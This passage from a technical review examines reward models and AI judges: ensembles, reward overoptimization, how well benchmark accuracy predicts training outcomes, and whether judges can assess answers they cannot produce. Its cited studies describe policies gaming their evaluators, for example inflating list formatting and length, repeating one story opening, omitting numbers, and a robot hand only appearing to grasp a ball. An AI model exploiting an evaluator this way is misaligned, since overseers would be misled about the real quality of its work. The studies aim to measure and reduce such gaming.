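Ensembles added to the benefits of size and data, and their advantage did not fade as their members grew. With noisy labels and the disagreement rule, the ensemble's best-of-n choices beat those of single proxies of the same size 61% of the time at 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion. Most of the benefit came from the first four members, so the extra compute is modest. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced it further by giving one 1.3-billion-parameter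 network three separate output layers, which led to gold scores similar to those from three complete reward models.

### Pretraining again at the same size

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network differ enough to catch one another's errors. They pretrained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which also determined the text sample used in each run. They then fine-tuned each network five times on human preference labels for each of two tasks, summarization and chatbot replies, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

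These 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out pairs. For summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But under optimization, when each chose the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, at every size. A reward model's choices also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from the others, so those models had evidently inherited some of the same errors. Larger models did not close this gap in scores.

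Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than single models or ensembles that shared one run. The researchers used best-of-n to select summaries and had a larger T5 reward model compare them with summaries from the starting policy. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five separate runs.

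This effect comes from pretraining but doesn't require a larger model. Five runs take about five times the compute of one, but no single run has to be bigger. A developer might get a similar effect from networks that different companies have already pretrained, although the panel studies found that AI judges from different families still share many mistakes.

An earlier experiment supports this. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors. They attributed this partly to the reward models all starting from the same language model.

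Reward models from separate pretraining runs still shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble of them, the share of its replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length, while a policy trained to make summaries factually consistent made them shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting a number wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

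The researchers' explanation is that an ensemble's members score answers differently near the borderline between good and bad in their training data, but farther from that borderline they can all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. An ensemble protects against errors that depend on the random seed, but not against errors that all members share because of the preference data or the standard training method.

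Larger reward models still helped protect against overoptimization. With the most diverse ensembles, the larger evaluator's scores fell during reinforcement learning only when the ensemble members had 220 million parameters. Such falls were much more common with single reward models.

### What simulated labels leave out

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles could prevent overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they could only reduce it. Part of the difference probably comes from the labels. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold evaluator and, in the noisy runs, reversed a random quarter of them. Random reversals don't favor any particular kind of answer, so they don't teach a reward model a consistent mistake. But if human labelers tend to favor long or confident answers, every reward model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and neither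 an ensemble nor a larger dataset from the same people will remove the error.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold evaluator fooled by the same trick would have recorded a success.

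The choice of gold evaluator may also exaggerate the value of size. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had the same architecture as the gold evaluator and half as many parameters, so some of its advantage could come from resembling the model it was trained to imitate. Coste and colleagues reduce this concern, because they saw similar trends with size and data using a gold evaluator from another project. But none of their proxies had more than 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the reward models developers use now.

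How much overoptimization Eisenstein and colleagues found depended on the evaluator. One evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human preferences as the reward models they were testing. When they instead used Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

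## Whether test accuracy predicts how an evaluator performs in training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, because training a policy against every candidate would cost too much. Skywork's gains from better labels were mostly in these scores. If benchmark accuracy predicts how a reward model performs in training, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model should train better policies than the 70-billion-parameter model it beat. If accuracy predicts little, post-training might raise test scores without making an evaluator any safer to optimize against, and Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization would matter more.

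### Training story writers against AI judges

Raychev and colleagues compared static accuracy with training results for judges of creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had won more votes. This gold evaluator then labeled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers trained proxy judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

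Each model size had an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold evaluator's verdicts. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the argument written first. At 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training on written reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 64.7%. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

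Each judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy through online direct preference optimization. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the verdicts cancel out, the training program discards the pair. Otherwise, it adjusts the policy to favor the winning story over the losing one. The policy writes new stories at every step, so the judge soon has to compare text unlike the Reddit stories it learned from.

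Every ten steps, the researchers collected sample stories for the gold evaluator to compare, then converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

In seven of the eight settings where the researchers matched the sizes, the answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating.

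| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. Three of the intervals include zero. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

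The most accurate version of a single judge also did not train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the one with 82.3%. This fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' tentative suggestion that a reward model's loss on held-out pairs determines how robust it is.

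The same kind of judge produced a clear case of overoptimization. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against it reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320 but fell to 501 by step 460, while the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1971. A policy trained against the original Qwen3 model, which was only 60% accurate as a judge, had a gold rating of 542 at step 460. The policy trained against the trained judge was therefore 261 points above that figure at its best, but 41 points below it by step 460. A developer could have kept the better policy by stopping early, but would have needed something like the gold evaluator to know when to stop.

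A short calculation by Raychev and colleagues shows how two judges with the same accuracy can have different effects. Let Δ measure how far training has moved the policy toward the story that the gold evaluator prefers:

Δ = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

A judge compares two stories, y⁺ and y⁻, of which y⁺ is the preferred one. The training penalty depends on Δ = log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and a fixed reference policy give a story. If the judge picks y⁺, the penalty is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and β is a constant. If it picks y⁻, the penalty is −log σ(−βΔ). The gradients of these penalties determine how the policy's weights change. They differ by exactly β times the gradient of Δ, so the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair.

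Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, so both score 80% on a test of static accuracy. One makes scattered errors, which push the policy in many directions and partly cancel out. The other always errs in favor of twist endings, so the policy learns to write them. The researchers didn't measure whether errors of this kind explain their results.

### What larger judges added

Larger judges still helped when they were much bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five highest ratings was 1467 for a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 1513 for 8 billion and 1630 for 14 billion. Reasoning judges also benefited from size, but less consistently, as their average fell from 1488 at 8 billion parameters to 1437 at 14 billion.

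Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy, judge and format. Each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges, which correspond to expected win rates of 69% and 66%. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it describes these runs but can't be relied on to predict others.

On the same measure, answer-only judges led reasoning judges by an average of 107 points, somewhat less than the 145 points that the formula associates with doubling an answer-only judge's size. Training the judge made a much larger difference. The policy's peak rating was 961 with a trained 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge and 476 with an untrained one, a gap more than three times the gain associated with doubling the judge's size. This comparison is rough because the ratings come from separate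 tournaments, but it is still good evidence that post-training can make a judge more useful in training, as well as more accurate on a test.

### How far to trust the gold ratings

The gold evaluator was an answer-only judge and, like the proxies, a Qwen3 model. On unfamiliar stories, it might share biases with the answer-only proxies that it doesn't share with the reasoning judges. Part of the answer-only proxies' lead would then come from this resemblance. The apparent benefit of size could also come partly from resemblance, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

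Raychev and colleagues made a limited check with a second judge, Qwen3-235B. It preferred the story from the policy trained against an answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%), so the check was inconclusive. The count was 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, and no people rated the stories.

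The highly rated stories were also obviously repetitive. In one setting with an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot detect this repetition across the full set.

The gap between accuracy and training results is harder to dismiss than the ranking of the two formats, because the same gold evaluator labeled the accuracy test and rated the finished policies. Judges that agreed with it more often on human-written stories still produced policies that it rated lower.

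### RewardBench and its successor

The first RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Ai2 drew many of the pairs from existing benchmarks. The set also includes working and faulty versions of the same code, and requests that a model should or shouldn't refuse.

For *RewardBench 2*, Ai2 collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Most come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the evaluator has to score the correct one highest. Ai2 obtained wrong answers in several ways. For factual questions, it told some models to include subtle errors and kept an answer only if two AI judges agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked whether the answer complied. For mathematics, Ai2 chose answers by majority vote among models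 and then checked every item by hand. A final category has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the evaluator avoids strong preferences among them.

Scores are about 20 points lower on average than on the first version, and the format could account for much of the drop. An evaluator that prefers the correct answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three wrong answers only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The material is also harder, and most of the leading models score below 50% on precise instructions. Some developers may also have tuned their models to the first version. Scores on the two versions matched less closely for outside reward models than for those Ai2 trained.

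Ai2's own reward models support Ahrabian and colleagues' finding that the base model's post-training affects static accuracy. With the same combined preference data, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without post-training scored 64.9, and one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. One built on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.1. Post-training the base added about 8 points, while nearly nine times as many parameters added about 3. Ai2 tried fewer training settings at the larger size, so this comparison may understate the benefit of size.

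### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Ai2 then tested whether scores on the new benchmark predict results in use. For best-of-n, it used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a strong correlation, 0.87, with the quality of the answers picked. But picking the best of 16 answers produces a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the model that wrote them, so it is a weak form of optimization against a reward model.

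For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which Ai2 had made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. The table shows five reward models of the same size, trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. The Tulu preference data came from Ai2, and the Skywork data came from an earlier Skywork collection. The last two columns show average scores on sets of standard tests. Before reinforcement learning, Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 on the set used to evaluate that training.

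| Starting model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but it barely improved the policy in reinforcement learning. The reward model and the policy started from different post-trained versions of the same pretrained network (Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), so a difference in pretraining can't explain this. *RewardBench 2* attributes the poor result to this mismatch in post-trained models. The researchers didn't establish why the mismatch matters so much, but the performance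 gap remained when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Changing the preference data had a smaller effect of the same kind. Replacing the Tulu data with Skywork's raised the benchmark score by 5.6 points but lowered the best-of-16 score by 4.4 and the reinforcement learning score by 1. Another reward model trained on the Tulu data reached 60.3 in reinforcement learning, so the one-point difference could be noise. The policy was trained on prompts from the Tulu data, which may have given an advantage to reward models trained on the same prompts.

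Reward models that shared the policy's starting model and prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. One reward model that Ai2 deliberately trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1, and its policy finished at 38.0. A reward model evidently has to be reasonably accurate, but in these runs accuracy beyond that point brought no visible benefit. The researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint, so their results don't show which reward models would have held up longest if training had continued.

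### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the models that had been trained using different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each of nine reward models chose a winning answer, and a lower-ranked answer was picked at random as the loser. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's set of winners and losers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the copies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

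Larger reward models did not consistently produce better policies. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model produced the lowest-rated policy, at 1172, slightly below the original Llama's 1178. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a rating of 1204, while the 20-billion-parameter version led to 1173. The two Athene reward models produced the highest-rated policies, with 1216 at 70 billion parameters and 1209 at 8 billion, a difference within the margin of error. These reward models differ in data and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

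Accuracy on a separate set of human votes predicted the ratings best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, and the final ratings. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings. But with only nine policies, the usual 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before identifying the best.

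The study also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted training results better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. It suggests that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. An average can hide such a weakness, and it also hides whether errors are scattered or consistent.

How well a reward model ranked chatbots barely predicted how well it worked in training. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes on hard prompts, the lowest figure in the comparison. Yet its ranking of 20 chatbots correlated at 0.95 with the human ranking, the highest of any reward model. As with Thakur and colleagues' trivia judges, errors on individual answers need not spoil a ranking, but each one still affects a policy's training.

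### Designing a test that predicts training

A benchmark may predict training badly because it uses the wrong pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied this in mathematics, where correct answers provide a true reward and human disagreement doesn't interfere. They took 14 open reward models, had each choose among up to 1,024 solutions per problem, and measured how far the proxy's score departed from the true reward:

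γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, f is the curve fitted to the true reward, and g is the proxy's curve. Both integrals run from zero to the strongest optimization tested. A lower γ means the proxy follows true quality more closely. Suppose the proxy's score follows g = x up to x = 2.5, while true quality follows f = x(1 − 0.2x). Then γ is 0.5. Changing the 0.2 in f to 0.1 lowers γ to 0.2.

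Lower values of γ were associated with better results in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs for a test that would predict it with less computation. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that six of these designs explained for one of the two policies.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation explained |
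|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 without preference training | 3% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 without preference training | 18% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 21% |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 92% |
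| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The top row shows the design of the mathematics questions in the first RewardBench. The correct solutions were written by people and averaged 219 tokens, while the wrong ones came from an early GPT-4, which tended to be wordy. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short answers, without checking any mathematics. Having GPT-4o rewrite the correct solutions raised their average to 407 tokens and reduced the difference in length, and taking wrong solutions from many models tested the reward model on a wider range of errors.

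Other studies also favor tests with several answers per prompt. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy at picking the best of several answers predicted best-of-n results better than accuracy at judging pairs did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy had only a weak positive relationship with policy performance and that reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. In their conference presentation, Wen, Lou and colleagues advise developers with a fixed budget to add answers per prompt before adding prompts.

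Even a well-designed test can be tuned too closely to one measure. One of Kim and colleagues' designs explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in those results. They advise using γ to help design benchmarks, but not as the goal.

### What each lever has been shown to improve

Using a larger pretrained model has the most consistent evidence of improving how an evaluator performs under optimization. Larger models helped in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues when the model family and labels were held fixed, although in both cases a related model graded the results. The human votes in Frick and colleagues' study show that the advantage can disappear when other parts of the training setup differ.

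Better preference data has greatly raised static accuracy, but the evidence that it improves training is mixed. Raychev and colleagues' answer-only judges worked far better in training after learning from 21,800 labeled pairs, but Ai2's change of dataset raised a benchmark score without improving the policy. Skywork's newer labels may well help in training too, but their 17-point benchmark gain doesn't establish that.

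Training judges with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning raised both their static accuracy and the best rating a policy reached, but it did not make them safe to use for longer training. Across the eight matched settings, policies trained against reasoning judges ended an average of 130 points below their peaks, compared with 60 points for policies trained against answer-only judges.

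Matching the reward model to the policy improved reinforcement learning but lowered the benchmark score. Ai2 therefore advises developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. This takes preference data and some fine-tuning, but no new pretraining.

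## Whether a judge can assess work it could not do itself

Matching a reward model to its policy won't help if the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This problem gets worse as policies improve, because evaluators have to choose between answers to problems they might be unable to solve. If judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, developers will need stronger base models to judge harder work, but if it takes less, they can keep improving judges built on the models they already have.

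Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. Unlike a solver, a judge comparing two answers can also use the point where they diverge to decide where to look, and it can reject an answer after finding one definite mistake.

But many answers can't be checked quickly. To decide which of two answers about a drug interaction is right, a judge has to know something about the drugs. If it doesn't, it will still give a verdict, probably based on things it can assess, such as length, organization or a confident tone.

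### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from questions with verifiable answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, style is little help in telling which is correct. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge with college-level exam questions, 98 test reasoning with logic puzzles and similar problems, 56 come from mathematics competitions and 42 from programming contests.

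On JudgeBench, a judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that flipped a coin for each order would pick the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs. Chance is 50% only for an evaluator that ignores the order, such as a reward model, so judges' and reward models' scores are not directly comparable.

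Models seem to have particular trouble judging mistakes like their own. When Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude scored 44.8% as a judge on them, compared with 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs. Claude's pairs appear harder in general, but GPT-4o beat Claude on them with 53.9%, even though it was the weaker judge on the original set.

The study includes several comparisons in which mainly one thing changed.

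| What changed | Judge | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the base model | Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | 40.9, 52.3, 56.9 |
| Prompt | GPT-4o, told to write its own answer first | 50.9 to 56.6 |
| Training as a judge | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned by Skywork | 40.9 to 53.4 |
| Training as a judge | Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned by Skywork | 52.3 to 57.4 |
| Computation per verdict | OpenAI's o3-mini, from low to high reasoning effort | 70.6 to 80.9 |

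Reasoning models did best. o3-mini scored 80.9% at its high setting (the earlier figure of 86.2 is an average that counts the four subjects equally), and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%. The best non-reasoning model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.3%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are more useful for showing what improves a judge than how good judges are now.

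The o3-mini comparison is especially informative because only the amount of reasoning changed. Going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on programming, but by only 4 to 5 points on knowledge (from 63.0% to 67.5%) and mathematics. Mathematics had less room to improve, since o3-mini already scored 83.9% at low effort. More thinking apparently doesn't make up for not knowing the answer, which fits the case for pretraining.

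Skywork's newer 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model complicates that conclusion, because it scored 76.6% on the knowledge pairs without writing any reasoning. Skywork's earlier reward model, built on the same base model, had scored 59.1%, so the improvement did not require a larger one.

### Training a judge to reason

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models to reason before giving a verdict, using 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers and no human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 requests from chatbot users, a language model slightly altered each request and answered the altered version, and this plausible answer served as the rejected one.

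The training method, called GRPO, has the judge write several judgments of the same pair of responses. Each judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm raises the probability of judgments that score above the group's average. Without being shown how to reason, the judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses.

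The table compares the trained judges with their starting models and with DeepSeek-R1. The last column comes from the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (Frick and colleagues' benchmark) that has objectively correct answers. Each pair in that part appears in only one order, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Parameters | JudgeBench | Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
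| Llama 3.1, untrained as a judge | 8 billion | 32.3 | 54.7 |
| J1 | 8 billion | 42.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3, untrained as a judge | 70 billion | 48.6 | 65.7 |
| J1 | 70 billion | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 68.9 | 76.5 |

Training helped at both sizes, but the larger model gained more. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge still did worse than the untrained 70-billion-parameter one. On RewardBench, much of which covers chat and safety, the larger J1 judge scored 93.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.6. R1's advantage was on questions with checkable answers.

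Part of the small judge's difficulty with JudgeBench came from the order of the answers rather than a lack of knowledge. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct answer 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained versions that score each answer separately, which avoids the effect of order. This removed most of the effect of model size on JudgeBench, where the 8-billion-parameter version scored 57.7% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0%. But on the correctness questions in Preference Proxy Evaluations, with ties counted as errors, the larger version still led by 65.0% to 53.8%.

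Learning to solve problems didn't automatically improve judging either. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same two Llama models on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning. These versions scored 30.5 and 46.0 on JudgeBench, slightly below the ordinary Llama models.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, added a step before reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5 models on about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their prompt has the judge decide whether a request calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. If it calls for reasoning, the judge solves the problem, then compares the two answers with its own solution. If it is chat, the judge writes a weighted list of criteria.

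The 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 85.8 to 89.5 with reinforcement learning alone, to 90.8 with the instructions about criteria and problem types, and to 91.4 when training also included the stronger models' judgments. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but on this test it accounted for about two thirds of the gain, and the stronger models' judgments added only 0.6 points. This weakens the objection that a well-trained judge's ability simply comes from larger models.

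Written reasoning also helped when the training data was the same. Averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with the full method scored 81.2, while one of the same size trained to give only the verdict scored 77.4. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, though, reasoning judges were usually worse at training policies. A 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge averaged 79.6, higher than a 70-billion-parameter reward model (78.8) and a 340-billion-parameter one (77.1). But within the Qwen2.5 family, scores rose with size, from 73.9 at 7 billion parameters to 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion, and larger models again gained more from the training.

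An example from the study shows that reasoning can help a judge check facts, but the judge still has to rely on what it knows. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer was a tidy list that included "painful red or yellow skin lesions", and the other explained fewer symptoms more accurately. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the list, praising its organization. The RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. It objected to the skin lesions, but also to "vision loss", which sickle-cell disease can cause by damaging the retina.

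Reinforcement learning may also stop improving a judge's accuracy while still improving other qualities. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained from Google's Gemma 4 26B on about 263,000 examples, with rewards for choosing the correct side and for giving scores close to the labeled ones. The scores kept getting closer to the labels after accuracy had stopped rising. That plateau could be due to the base model or to errors in the labels.

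### Several judgments of the same pair

A developer can also run a judge several times on the same pair and take the majority verdict. Suppose each judgment has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent. The majority of five is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Five votes therefore raise accuracy from 60% to 68%, and more votes would raise it further. But judgments from the same model usually share errors. If the judge is always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest because it lacks some fact, every vote on a given pair is the same and accuracy stays at 60%.

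Most judges probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A judge might have an 80% chance of being right on half the pairs and a 40% chance on the other half, which again averages 60%. Five votes would make it right 94% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second, for an average of 63%. Because voting strengthens whichever way the judge already leans on each pair, a very large number of votes would make it right on all of the first half and wrong on all of the second, and its accuracy would drop to 50%.

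Actual gains are close to the pessimistic case. Taking 32 judgments raised the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge from 59.2% to 61.9% on the correctness questions. If every judgment had been independent and equally likely to be right, the result would have been about 85%. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved by only 0.8 points. The small judge gained most in mathematics, from 70.0% to 76.6%, perhaps because calculation errors vary from one attempt to the next, unlike gaps in knowledge.

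Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge to benefit more from repeated sampling. Their DeepSeek-GRM, built on Google's Gemma 2 27B, writes principles suited to the request, critiques each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10. Each sample may apply different principles, so adding up the scores across samples combines several perspectives. It also separates answers that would tie in a single judgment.

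DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9 over four benchmarks with one sampled judgment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Gemma 2 without this training gained only 0.6 points from using eight judgments instead of one, compared with 2.7 for DeepSeek-GRM. The researchers also trained a second reward model to recognize sound critiques. Counting only the 16 of 32 judgments that this second model scored highest raised the average to 72.8.

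Those gains are smaller when measured against a better single judgment. The score of 67.9 came from sampling with some randomness, but a single judgment scored 69.9 when the judge always picked the most probable next token. Compared with 69.9, 32 votes added 1.1 points, and filtering the votes brought the total gain to 2.9.

The study also tested whether extra sampling could replace a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter model also trained as a judge, and eight filtered votes did better. This is good evidence that extra computation during judging can substitute for size, but only on a benchmark where many pairs are easy. On the correctness questions in Preference Proxy Evaluations, 32 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's score only from 59.8 to 60.4, and filtering raised it to 63.2. A reward model that Liu, Wang and colleagues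 trained on the same base, without written reasoning, scored 66.7.

### Solving and judging the same problems

The most direct evidence comes from studies in which one model both solves a problem and judges other answers to it. Tan and colleagues did this with the JudgeBench questions, and their results for three models show how much the relation between solving and judging depends on the subject.

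| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Programming, solving | Programming, judging | All subjects, solving | All subjects, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

In mathematics, the models were better at judging answers than at solving problems. Gemini solved 21 of the 56 problems but judged 36 pairs correctly in both orders. Even if those 36 included all 21 problems it had solved, it judged at least 15 of the 35 it had failed correctly. Guessing at random in each order would get about nine of those 35 right on average. But a judge that consistently favored the longer answer, for example, could also get about half of them right, so the result is only suggestive. Gemini might also have solved some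 of the 35 on another attempt.

The pattern reversed in programming. Claude solved 37 of the 42 problems but judged only 27 pairs correctly, so it misjudged at least ten problems that it could solve. Finding a subtle bug by reading someone else's program may be harder than writing a new program. Developers can easily get around this by running the code.

Other studies find that models judge better when they can solve the problem. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) had models look for the first wrong step in a worked solution. On every dataset, every model did better on problems it had solved itself. But an easy problem is easy both to solve and to check, so the association doesn't prove that being able to solve a problem makes a model better at judging it.

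In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested judges with and without the correct answer. Better solvers were generally better judges when they didn't have the answer, but all the judges reached roughly 95% accuracy when they did. The researchers conclude that solving ability limits judging ability. The experiment shows that having the answer is enough to judge accurately, but not that it is necessary, because a judge with the answer can compare final results without looking for a mistake.

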